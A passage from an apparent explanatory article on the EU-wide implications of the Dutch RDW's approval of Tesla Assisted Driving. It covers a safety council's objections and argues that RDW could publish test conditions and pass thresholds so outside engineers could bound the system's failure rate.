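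The decision could soon apply across the EU. The European Transport Safety Council, a Brussels non-profit, objected in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that a committee meeting behind closed doors could allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads. According to the council's *Q&A* (2026) on the system, now called Tesla Assisted Driving, member states may vote on 15 December 2026.

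Some of the evidence, such as the design of the network or the recordings, is probably a trade secret. The conditions RDW tested, the number of encounters in each, the pass thresholds and the number of software versions that failed would reveal much less about how the system works. With these figures, an outside engineer could calculate an upper bound on the failure rate and see which conditions have no bound.
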